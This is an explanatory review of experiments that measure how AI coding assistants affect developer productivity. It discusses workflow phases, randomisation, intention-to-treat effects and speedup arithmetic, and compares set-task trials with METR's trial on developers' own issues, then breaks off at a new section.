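# Measuring the productivity effect of AI coding assistants: experiments on single tasks and on whole workflows

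## The phases of software work and the parts of a controlled experiment

AI coding assistants are programs, built on large language models, that help people write software. The first widely used one was GitHub Copilot, released in June 2022, which suggested code as the developer typed. Coding agents, which came later, take a task described in ordinary words, then edit the files and run the tests themselves. Some firms now produce most of their code with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company where, by April 2026, about 90% of proposed changes carried the company's own label for AI-written work.

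The measured effect of AI coding assistants on productivity depends heavily on which stage of the work researchers measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store code and work on it together. They estimate that adopting autocomplete and then agents raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180% and the number of releases (packaged versions of the software) by 30%. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 studies of coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or closely related outcomes, with a typical study using about five. Studies even measured time differently, with some stopping the clock when a colleague approved a change and others when the change was merged into the shared code. Wittig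 and colleagues concluded that such results can usually be compared only by direction (faster or slower), not by size.

### From request to release

Suppose the customers of an online shop ask for a button that downloads their invoices. Someone on the team records the request as an issue, an entry in a shared list of work, and the team decides whether to do it and when. The developer who takes it on plans the change and reads the existing code to find out where invoices come from and what else depends on them. The developer then writes the code on a branch, a separate line of the codebase where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else, tests the button by hand and with small programs that check the code automatically, and fixes what fails.

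Once the work looks finished, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to inspect the change. A colleague reads it, comments, perhaps asks for corrections, and eventually approves it. The developer then merges the branch into the main code. Later, the team packages the main code, including everyone else's merged changes, into a release.

The phases of software work are planning, reading code, coding, testing, review and release. A code change passes from one phase to the next at the issue, the pull request and the merge, and researchers like these events because they leave timestamps. No comparable event marks when a developer stops reading and starts coding. The order is also loose in practice, since a reviewer's objection sends the change back to coding, and teams test both before and after the merge.

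The start and end of the path are harder to define than the middle. DORA's *What's your bottleneck?*, a one-page chart from a research programme on software delivery, starts well before coding, with the idea, its priority and its design. It also splits the release into two steps, because a team can deliver new code to users with the feature switched off, then activate it for a few of them before the rest. An experimenter who counts releases has to choose which step's date to use.

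Each phase takes labour, meaning the hours a person spends working on the change. Between phases, the change mostly waits for a reviewer to open it or for the next release date. Davis and Edwards, in *How to use value stream mapping to improve software delivery*, advise teams to draw the steps on a whiteboard and write down the wait between each pair. They argue that rough figures are enough because some steps take minutes and others days, and saving minutes hardly matters in a process that lasts many days.

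He and colleagues similarly used timestamps to split each change's elapsed time into coding (first commit until the pull request opens), pickup (until a human first reviews it) and review (until it is merged or closed). Only pickup comes close to pure waiting. Coding time can include a night's sleep or a day on another project, and review time includes the author's delays in replying. The total excludes planning and reading before the first commit, and the wait between merge and release. Even so, at the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of changes took about 66 hours or more. Among changes with a written comment from a human reviewer, that threshold peaked near 114 hours.

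### Where the working week goes

Survey estimates of the time developers spend coding range from about a tenth of the week to more than half, and much of the difference comes from what counts as coding. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 to divide their last five working days among sixteen activities. The developers reported spending 12% of their time on meetings and communication, about 11% on coding new features, 9% on debugging, 6% on design and 5% on code review. The survey counted debugging, writing tests and tidying old code separately, which keeps the coding figure low. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites an industry survey in which coding exceeds 60% when it includes related work such as debugging.

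In the most recent breakdown of developers' time, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), 21 developers at the business-software company SAP estimated that they spent 29% of a regular week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. Microsoft, summarizing studies from across the industry, estimates that developers spend roughly 15% of the day writing new code and 25–30% on hands-on work including testing and debugging.

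All of these figures are uncertain. Only 8% of the Microsoft developers whom Kumar and colleagues invited completed the survey, which ran during a company-wide security push. The SAP group is tiny, and its members had volunteered for a study of AI tools. Both groups estimated their own hours. Still, the range makes a large difference to the possible savings. If AI halved the time for writing new code and changed nothing else, it would free about 5% of the week if that work takes 11% of it, and about 15% if it takes 29%. The narrow definition suits autocomplete, which helps mostly while someone types, but a broader one makes more sense for agents that also run tests and fix failures.

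AI also changes what happens inside a phase. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organisation METR ran a trial and labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks. Developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more. Developers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) similarly felt that most activities took less time with AI, especially writing code, and that only reviewing code took more. Timing only the typing would therefore overstate the saving, because it would leave out the added time spent prompting and checking. The sensible way to time the coding phase is to start when the developer turns to writing the change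 and stop when the code is ready to test, including everything in between.

### Random assignment and its vocabulary

Comparing people who use a tool with people who don't can mislead because of selection effects. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the developers who adopted AI early were opening far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they adopted it, by nearly two standard deviations. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore have overstated AI's effect.

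A controlled experiment avoids the problem by assigning the tool at random. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes random assignment as using a coin flip, a die roll or a lottery to decide which group each participant joins. Because assignment doesn't depend on skill or enthusiasm, the groups are alike on average, even in traits that nobody recorded. They can still differ by chance in any one experiment. In the METR trial, the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition were slightly harder. Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw comparison, and 19% longer after the researchers adjusted for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be.

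The unit of randomisation is whatever the experimenter assigns at random to work with or without AI. In software it can be a task, a developer, a team or a stretch of time. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, another organisation that runs field trials, the choice affects statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that is really there), spillovers between groups, and whether the experiment is practical. Tasks are plentiful, so an experimenter can randomise many of them with few people. Randomising developers who share reviewers can cause interference between the groups. Developers with AI open more pull requests, the review queue grows, and developers without AI wait longer too. The comparison group then looks worse than it would have in a world without AI, which makes the tool look better than it is. Assigning whole teams with separate review queues removes most of this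 interference but leaves far fewer units. If teams are randomised but the outcome is each developer's output, the design is what EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Cluster Randomization* calls cluster randomised, and twenty teams of ten provide much less information than two hundred independent developers.

The design involves chance, so the result does too, and a confidence interval expresses how much. Suppose a trial finds that AI cut the time for a task by 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 38%. If the experimenters reran the trial many times and computed an interval the same way each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many units. The interval accounts only for chance, so an experiment on an unrepresentative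 task can produce a narrow interval around an effect that does not carry over to real work.

Participants also don't always follow their random assignment. Suppose a firm raffles off 100 licences, only 60 of the winners ever open the tool, and those 60 save 10% of their time. IZA World of Labor explains that the intention-to-treat effect compares the groups as the raffle formed them, regardless of who took up the offer. Here it is a 6% time saving, because the other 40 winners saved nothing. Dropping those 40 from the comparison would bring back the selection effect, because the people who opened the tool probably differ from those who didn't.

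The 6% is what the firm gains by handing out licences. Dividing it by the difference in use between the groups, 0.6, gives the effect on actual users, 10%. J-PAL's *Threats and Analysis* describes this as adjusting for the fact that not everyone in the treatment group took the treatment and some in the comparison group did. Use in the comparison group matters more each year. If 20 of 100 developers in that group use an AI tool of their own, the difference in use shrinks to 40 points and the intention-to-treat effect to 4%, even though the tool is as good as before. According to a 2025 DORA survey that *Knowledge Activation* cites, 90% of developers had already adopted AI tools.

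### One change, four speedups

In a hypothetical example, a change takes 10 hours of labour: 2 for planning and reading code, 4 for coding, 2 for testing, and 2 for a colleague's review. It is released 40 working hours after work starts because it spends 30 of those hours waiting. AI then cuts the coding time to 2 hours, including time spent prompting the AI and checking its output, and changes nothing else.

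Speedup means the time needed without AI divided by the time needed with it.

| What the experimenter times | Without AI | With AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding phase | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2.00 |
| All of the author's labour | 8 hours | 6 hours | 1.33 |
| Everyone's labour | 10 hours | 8 hours | 1.25 |
| Start of work to release | 40 hours | 38 hours | 1.05 |

All four are correct. Each row subtracts the same two hours from a different total. Percentages are also easy to misread. Microsoft mentions studies in which AI cut the time for certain coding tasks by up to 56%, which is a speedup of about 2.3, though "56% faster" sounds like a speedup of 1.56. A later section gives the general formula that links the share of work AI touches to the overall speedup.

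The two middle rows have similar values but lead to different forecasts. A team with 40 hours of total labour to spend on changes like this one used to finish four and can now finish five, a ratio of 1.25. Counting only authors' time, 40 hours used to cover five changes and now covers between six and seven, a ratio of 1.33. Those changes need over 13 hours of colleagues' review, up from 10, so output rises by a factor of 1.33 only if reviewers have the extra time.

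The last row is also based on the assumption that the waiting time stays at 30 hours. If the reviewer goes through the queue once each morning, finishing the code two hours earlier in the afternoon doesn't get it reviewed any sooner. If the team releases every Friday and the two hours get the change in just before the cutoff, the change is released a week earlier.

Researchers disagree about which of these numbers an experiment should report. Someone choosing between two coding tools wants the first, a manager paying salaries wants the third, and the customer waiting for the invoice button cares only about the fourth. The choice depends on who the result is for, but also on how easily each number can be measured. A saving of two hours is easy to detect in four hours of coding. When the whole process takes 40 hours and one reviewer's holiday can add a week, an experiment needs a great many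 changes to distinguish the same saving from chance.

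## The case for timing one set task

An experimenter can make a two-hour saving easier to detect by measuring work short enough that two hours is a large part of it. The simplest way is to give everyone the same programming task, let a random half use AI, and compare how long the two groups take.

The main argument for this design is that it reduces variation between tasks. Developers' own tasks range from a one-line fix to a month-long rewrite, and an experiment that mixes them needs a great many to detect a moderate effect of AI. With a single task, only the people differ. Everyone starts from the same files and stops at the same point, usually when a fixed set of automated tests passes, so nobody can look fast by attempting less. Participants also can't bias the result by choosing what to work on, which has become a serious problem in other designs. METR (2026) listed set tasks among its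 options for future experiments after developers in its second trial withheld work that they didn't want to do without AI.

### A toy web server in 2022

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot's general release, they hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it, though everyone could search the web. The task was to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript, a program that reads the text of a browser's request and returns the right file or error code. The starting files included twelve automated tests, which participants could read but not change. The recorded time ran from when a participant received the files to their first submission that passed all twelve tests. Pay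 fell with time, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the other group's 161. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, or a speedup of about 1.3 to 9 times. The experiment is good evidence that Copilot helped on this task, but very little evidence about whether it saved closer to a third of the time or three quarters.

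The average also leaves out 10 of the 45 people with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without it, because they didn't complete both the task and the survey. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the two groups of 35 who remained were comparable. The true effect was larger than 55.8% if weaker programmers were more likely to give up without Copilot, and smaller if strong programmers without Copilot decided that the job wasn't worth the money.

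The pay scale and the clock probably affected the measured times too. The average time without Copilot was past the point where pay stopped falling, so the slowest people had little financial reason to hurry, and the clock kept running during breaks. All four participants who took more than 300 minutes were in the group without Copilot, although Peng and colleagues report that the result holds when they are excluded.

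### Google's harder version

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, built on the web server task to design one closer to ordinary work at Google. They recruited 96 of the company's full-time engineers, all proficient in C++, and gave them ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code. The engineers had to add a service that logged messages from a fictional product, which meant searching Google's code, writing new code, updating the files that control how the program is built, and adjusting the tests. Half of them switched on three AI features: code completion, a paste function that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and a tool that edits code from a written instruction. The researchers counted only time spent in the code editor and related tools.

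The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without it took 114. All but three of the 96 engineers finished. Paradis and colleagues ran their main analysis on the logarithm of each person's time, which limits the influence of a few very slow people and expresses the effect as a percentage. Their preferred estimate, adjusted for differences between the engineers, is 21% less time with AI. The interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it includes zero.

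Without the adjustment, the difference between the groups was statistically significant, but part of it was due to chance. In the AI group, 44% of members said they coded for five or more hours a day, compared with 28% in the other group. These heavy coders were about 32% faster at the task, after allowing for who had AI. With 48 people in each group, a chance imbalance like this can move the estimate by several points.

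The popular claim that a set task needs only a small sample is therefore true for big effects and false for moderate ones. By the usual rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect when each group contains about

n = 16 × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of time (how much people differ) and δ is the size of the effect on the same logarithmic scale. At Google, σ was 0.69. A saving of 56% makes δ about 0.82, and a dozen people per group would be enough. A saving of 21% makes δ about 0.24, which calls for about 130 per group, and a saving of 10% for nearly 700. Turned around, the formula implies that 48 people per group could reliably detect only savings of about a third or more.

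The two results differ by a factor of more than two, and Paradis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that freelancers on Upwork differ from Google's staff. The task is at least as plausible a reason. A toy web server needs no knowledge of any other code, and the training data for the model behind Copilot probably included many published examples. Because the people, the tool and the task all changed between the two trials, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the difference. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, the larger number became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature the review covers, and every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect.

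### Newer tools and the problem of the comparison group

Both of those trials tested tools that mostly suggest code while a person writes it. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot with a coding agent called OpenHands. Twenty students who used Copilot regularly spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on problems such as fixing bugs in real open-source software. Their solutions were correct 35% more often with the agent, and they spent about half as much of their own time. Giving each person both tools cancels out differences in skill, which were the main source of noise at Google. But nobody worked without AI, so the study compares only two AI tools with each other. Several of the researchers worked for the company that develops OpenHands.

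It has become hard to keep a comparison group from using AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited online workers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. In their first pilot, 35% of those assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in a second pilot about 25% still did despite explicit warnings. If a quarter of the comparison group used AI, a real time saving of 40% would look like about a third. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by changing recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings.

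The same recordings show how much a result can depend on details of the task. In a pilot with 20 people, those with an AI chat assistant were significantly faster, but the recordings showed that people without AI were losing time to basic Python syntax unrelated to the library. Shen and Tamkin added a few syntax hints to the instructions for the main study of 52 people, and the difference in time was no longer significant (p = 0.391). The hints may have removed most of the effect, though the pilot was small enough for its result to have been luck. The main study's 35-minute limit also hides part of any gap, because 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time and nobody with AI did.

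The largest set-task experiment by far is a trial that Stanford researchers ran at an Indian IT services firm in July and August 2026. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a design with 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 of them to attend the single day of coding. They assigned 849 people to work without AI, 2,977 to use Copilot with a weaker model (Anthropic's Claude Haiku), and 2,980 to use Copilot with both Haiku and stronger Claude models. Before the trial, the firm removed everyone's existing AI tools.

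Participants had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven tasks that added features to an internal application. The firm had never published the application's code, so neither the participants nor the AI models could have seen it before. Participants could see how many tests their code passed, but not the tests themselves. The outcome is the share of available points each person earned. A task with no submission scores zero, so people who give up still count, which avoids the dropout problem in the web server experiment. However, the scores can't be converted into hours, because someone who earns 60% of the points instead of 40% hasn't necessarily become one and a half times as fast.

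The design's one weakness is that employees without coding skills, such as sales staff, all received AI. The researchers thought it unfair to make them program without it, so they assumed that these employees' performance without AI would be zero. That is probably close to the truth, but any effect for this group depends on that assumption. The registration lists no results.

### What a set task leaves out

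Participants can't choose the task, but researchers do, and their choice can bias the result in either direction. Bennett and colleagues excluded tasks that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, and Chen and colleagues picked problems that agents had failed to solve alone. Both choices make AI look less useful than it would on an ordinary mix of work. The toy web server task probably made it look more useful.

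Studying more tasks would help if researchers could say which kinds benefit most, but that work has barely started. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) planned to compare effects by type of coding task but dropped the comparison because the existing studies couldn't be sorted into meaningful categories. Wittig and colleagues warn against treating exercises, maintenance tasks and real issues as equivalent.

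A set task also comes with its requirements already worked out. Someone asked to build the invoice button from the earlier example would have to find out which invoices to include, what format to use, and whether customers want a button or a monthly email. Bennett and colleagues restore some of this difficulty by giving each participant one block of tasks as formal specifications and the other as transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague. They predicted that AI would help less with the transcripts. But each transcript contains everything needed to pass the tests, so participants never have to ask follow-up questions or discover that the colleague was wrong.

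Participants usually work on code that they have never seen. Developers who have maintained a project for years already know its code, so an AI that can find and explain the relevant parts should save them less time. METR's finding that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on their own projects fits this explanation, though that trial also differed from the others in its tools and tasks.

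Timing stops when the tests pass, which at most companies is about when the developer would open a pull request, so the measured time leaves out code review and release. Tests also measure quality narrowly, and Peng and colleagues say they didn't examine it. Researchers can add a human judge, but the judge must not know which condition each solution came from. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an industrial experiment with several set tasks, a team lead graded the solutions while knowing which ones came from engineers with an AI agent, so the grades could reflect the lead's opinion of AI.

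Developers may also finish sooner because they learn less about their own code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used a coding agent, and the rest used a chatbot that would help only with syntax, partly because the researchers doubted that they could enforce a ban on AI. The agent group was faster and more accurate, but did much worse on questions about the code it had just submitted. Everyone then had to extend their program without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but did worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code it started from. Shen and Tamkin's AI group also scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz about the library. A timed task doesn't measure this loss of understanding, which may make the code harder for the next developer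 to change. A later section covers experiments in which new developers receive finished code.

### From one task to a working week

The 55.8% saving from the web server task doesn't apply to a developer's whole week, because most of the week isn't coding. In a 40-hour week, it would mean an absurd saving of 22 hours. Applying it only to the coding hours would be more reasonable but still wrong, because those hours contain different kinds of work. The table below assumes 12 hours of coding, with a saving of 55.8% on small self-contained programs, Google's 21% on changes to existing services, and nothing on everything else.

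| Coding work | Hours per week | Time saved | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small self-contained programs | 2 | 55.8% | 1.1 |
| Changes to existing services | 6 | 21% | 1.3 |
| Other coding | 4 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |

The saving is 20% of coding time, or 6% of the week, using the middle of Google's interval. Across the whole interval, it ranges from 0.9 to 3.5 hours, or about 2% to 9% of the week.

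The second column is invented, and the experiments can't supply it, because timing a set task doesn't show how common that kind of work is. Doubling the hours spent on small programs, and taking those hours from changes to existing services, would give a noticeably larger saving from the same experiments. The zero in the third row is also a guess. The calculation also assumes that the developer would do the same work at the same pace without a stopwatch and a bonus for speed.

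Peng and colleagues extrapolated much more boldly, though only as a hypothetical. They noted that American computer and mathematical workers earned $464.8 billion in 2021, and that a 55.8% gain across all of them would have a notable effect on GDP. That would require the usual work of all 4.6 million to resemble writing a toy web server from a finished specification.

The finding holds for the task tested despite all of these objections. Random assignment is good evidence that Copilot caused the freelancers in 2022 to finish that server sooner, probably by at least a fifth. A company whose developers write many small programs to precise specifications can use that result almost directly, and a company choosing between two tools can test both on tasks resembling its own work.

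Researchers can also repeat the same task every year to see how much the tools have improved, until a model can solve it alone. After that, the completion time mostly reflects how quickly a person can paste the instructions and check the answer. Bennett and colleagues planned for this by having the AI models attempt all fourteen tasks without a person, so that they can compare those results with what people achieve using AI.

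## The case for randomising developers' own tasks

Experimenters can avoid guessing how common each kind of task is by taking work that developers were going to do anyway and randomly deciding, for each task, whether they may use AI. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025 and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers expected AI to make them faster and believed afterwards that it had, but their recorded times were longer with AI.

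### Sixteen developers and 246 issues

METR recruited 16 regular contributors to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were on average about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. They included the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the main Haskell compiler.

The trial had five steps:

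1. Each developer listed real issues from their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split the longer ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible.
2. For every issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. If not, they had to do without generative AI, though they could still use search engines.
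4. Developers worked through their issues in any order, usually recording their screens, and sent each change through the project's normal review.
5. They reported how long they had worked on each issue.

METR paid developers $150 an hour, whereas Peng and colleagues had paid their freelancers more for finishing sooner. METR's researchers worried that a bonus for finished issues would encourage developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Hourly pay gives developers no financial reason to hurry, but it applied equally with and without AI, so it doesn't obviously favour either condition.

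The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without, which took about two hours each on average. Allowing AI increased completion time by 19% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Before the coin flips, the developers had forecast a saving of 24%, and after the study they estimated a saving of 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result, and paid them more for more accurate predictions. Both groups' predictions were further off than the developers'.

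| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI, if the task takes 100 without | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning specialists' prediction | 62 | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 | 1.25 |
| Measured time | 119 | 0.84 |

A speedup below 1 means that the work took longer. The interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, and even 102 minutes is far from what the developers believed.

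### What the recorded times include

Developers reported only the time they spent actively working, in two parts. Initial time ran from understanding the issue to opening the pull request, including writing and testing the code. Post-review time covered making the corrections a reviewer asked for and resolving conflicts with other people's changes. In the earlier example of a change that needs 10 hours of labour and 30 hours of waiting, this method would count the developer's 8 hours but not the colleague's 2 hours of review or any of the waiting.

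Including corrections matters because code that is faster to write could take longer to correct. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections with AI and 9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 12% of the issues had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so the researchers assigned them the average correction time for the same condition. To test the effect of this, they assumed an hour of corrections for the unreviewed issues in one condition and none in the other, then swapped the two. The slowdown was 14% one way and 23% the other, so the missing reviews can't account for it. The researchers didn't time colleagues' reviews, so the trial can't show whether AI-assisted changes took longer to review.

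Self-reported times are a weak point, but they can be checked against the screen recordings. For the issues that were recorded, the slowdown was 25% measured by recording length and 24% by the developers' reported times.

### From times to a percentage

Issues vary so much in size that a simple comparison of averages depends heavily on which ones happened to get AI. The researchers therefore fitted a regression to the logarithm of the time:

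log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time an issue took. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, α is a constant, δ captures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The regression finds the values of α, β and δ that best fit the 246 issues. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so the percentage change in time is e^β − 1. β is about 0.174 and e^0.174 is 1.19, so an issue with AI took 19% longer than an issue without AI that had the same forecast.

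The forecasts are a fair control because developers made them before the coin flip, so its outcome can't have influenced them. They only need to be higher for harder issues, and they tracked actual time fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 on the issues without AI. Even if everyone forecast half the true time, the regression's constant would absorb the error. Developers had forecast that the issues later assigned to the AI group would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Controlling for the forecasts accounts for most of the difference between the raw 34% and the adjusted 19%.

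Because every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill largely cancel out. This and the forecasts make the trial surprisingly precise for one with 16 people. Its confidence interval implies that it had an 80% chance of detecting a time saving of about a fifth. Google's experiment, in which 96 engineers did one task each, had the same chance only if the saving was about a third.

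The 19% is an intention-to-treat effect. In the labelled recordings, developers used no AI on 16.4% of the issues where it was allowed, and they used it on 3 of the 54 issues where it wasn't. Dividing the 19% by the difference in use, as in the example of the raffled licences, gives a slowdown of about 24% on the issues where the coin flip determined whether the developer used AI.

### Where the time went

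To find out why work took longer, METR hired people to watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developers were doing, to within about ten seconds. The researchers then discarded recordings that showed rule-breaking, had technical faults or differed greatly in length from the reported time, which left 84 hours.

They published the results mainly as shares of total time. Newman (2025) points out in *Not So Fast*, an early analysis of the trial, that these shares are slightly misleading because issues took longer with AI, so the same percentage represents more minutes. The table below adjusts for this.

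| Activity | Time spent when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Less |
| Reading and searching for information | Less |
| Testing and debugging | About the same |
| Managing branches and the development setup | About the same |
| Writing prompts | New activity |
| Waiting for the AI | New activity, about 4% of the total |
| Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output | New activity, about 9% of the total |
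| No activity on screen | More |

Developers saved time on writing code and looking things up, but lost more time to prompting, waiting and checking. On an issue that took 119 minutes with AI, checking and cleaning up would account for about 11 minutes and waiting for about 5.

Checking took so long because much of the AI's code wasn't good enough for these projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code they used, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before deleting everything and writing the code by hand.

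The breakdown is weaker evidence than the 19%. Labellers started with the shorter recordings, which were cheaper to process, and the researchers told Newman that many of the issues with the largest slowdowns are missing from it. Developers also often didn't record the small corrections they made after a review. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary issues, but it can't show what went wrong on the worst ones.

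### Why the developers thought AI had saved time

The developers didn't have to use AI when it was available. If they had known that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, and the effect would have been close to zero. The researchers list the developers' over-optimism about AI as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. The others are the developers' familiarity with their code, the size of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's output, and its lack of the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have.

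Developers may also have been happy to work a little more slowly if the work felt easier. Several said working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. Someone who finishes a task less tired could conclude that it took less time.

However, AI didn't slow developers down on the issues where they had forecast a saving of a third or more, and the smaller the forecast saving, the larger the slowdown. Splitting a small trial this way gives noisy results, but the pattern suggests that the developers knew roughly which tasks suited AI and overestimated how much time it would save overall. A manager could reasonably ask developers where to use AI, but shouldn't rely on their estimates of how many hours it saves.

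This is a problem for survey evidence generally. In introducing a later survey on AI use, METR (2026) called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. People struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately, but surveys are cheap, and some questions are very hard to study any other way.

### Real work, with the task fixed in advance

Developers' own issues include most of what a set task leaves out, such as vague requirements, old code, a project's style rules, and reviewers who object. These difficulties occur in roughly the same proportions as in developers' normal work.

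METR fixed the list of issues before randomising them. In studies that count output, a developer using AI can look more productive without getting more done, by writing longer code that does the same thing or splitting one change into three pull requests. Neither makes an issue on a fixed list take less time.

The protection isn't complete, because developers can still do more or less work on the same issue. They added 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16) or to wordier code, but some of the extra time may have gone into extra work. The researchers doubt that this explains the slowdown, since developers who said AI had led them to expand their issues were slowed down less than the others. That evidence relies on the developers' own impressions, and their impressions of time were not very accurate.

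The issues also did not fully represent developers' normal work. Participants felt that the two-hour limit confined them to the smaller end of what they usually do. The trial also excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's code. One participant later said they had held back daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. They had also held back large, open-ended tasks, even though AI might have helped more with those. If others did the same, the trial underestimated how useful AI was to them. This problem, covered in a later section, became much worse as developers came to rely on AI.

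### How far the result reaches

The study had only 16 developers, and about 15 issues each is far too few to estimate the effect on any one of them. One participant reported that the interval for their own work ran from 200% more time to 40% less. Three quarters of the developers appear to have been slower with AI, but most of their individual estimates are nearly as uncertain.

The small group also affects the main interval, which came out somewhat wider when the researchers recalculated it with a method that treats both the developers and the issues as random samples. The original interval starts at 2%, so it wouldn't have to widen much to include zero. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that AI didn't save these developers 24% of their time than that it slowed them down.

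The trial's data support the earlier point that AI saves less time on code the developer already knows. Participants said AI helped when they were doing something new, such as writing a kind of test they had never written before. The slowdown was larger on issues where they rated themselves as experienced. They also knew things that weren't in the code, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it. The researchers say their results are consistent with a large speedup on small new projects or unfamiliar code, so the slowdown may not apply to a new employee's first month.

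The data give little support to some critics' objection that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Those who had used Cursor were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight issues with AI made no clear difference. At first, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. Then a second developer, who had misreported their experience, told the researchers about having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Adding that person's issues moved the estimated effect for the most experienced group to roughly zero, but two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps.

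Even a trial with very experienced AI users would be hard to interpret. In a reply that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, one of the researchers argued that heavy AI use might make people worse at programming without it. Their work without AI would then take longer, so AI would look more helpful even if it hadn't improved. Whether that counts as a real gain depends on the question. A company that will never take the tools away would want to compare against its current programmers, including any skills they have lost, while someone measuring what the AI itself contributes would want to compare against programmers who are still in practice.

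The objection that has held up best is that the developers used early tools. They completed most of the issues in February and March 2025, before the release of models such as Claude 4 Opus. Even then, the researchers had preliminary evidence that agents working alone could often implement the core of an issue, though they typically left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. One participant thought it more promising to run several agents at once and review each result while the others worked, which the trial wasn't set up to measure.

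The 19% slowdown is now a historical result, measured with tools from early 2025. METR began a similar trial in August 2025 and estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers returning from the original study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because some developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI never entered the trial. METR has since tried a design in which every participant uses AI. In the pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make one program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

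## The case for randomising access to the tool and counting output

A company can study an AI tool's effect by giving it to a random group of developers, leaving everyone to do their normal jobs, and comparing how much the two groups produce over the following months. Developers don't have to list their tasks or time their work, because the system that stores the code already logs every commit and pull request.

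The main advantage of this design is that developers do their real work, including the meetings, support duty and half-finished plans that a timed task leaves out. They can also change what they work on. METR's trial set its list of issues in advance, so an extra minor bug that AI enabled a developer to fix didn't count, whereas a company trial would count it as output. Company trials also last for months, which gives developers time to learn how to use the tool.

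### Three companies and 4,867 developers

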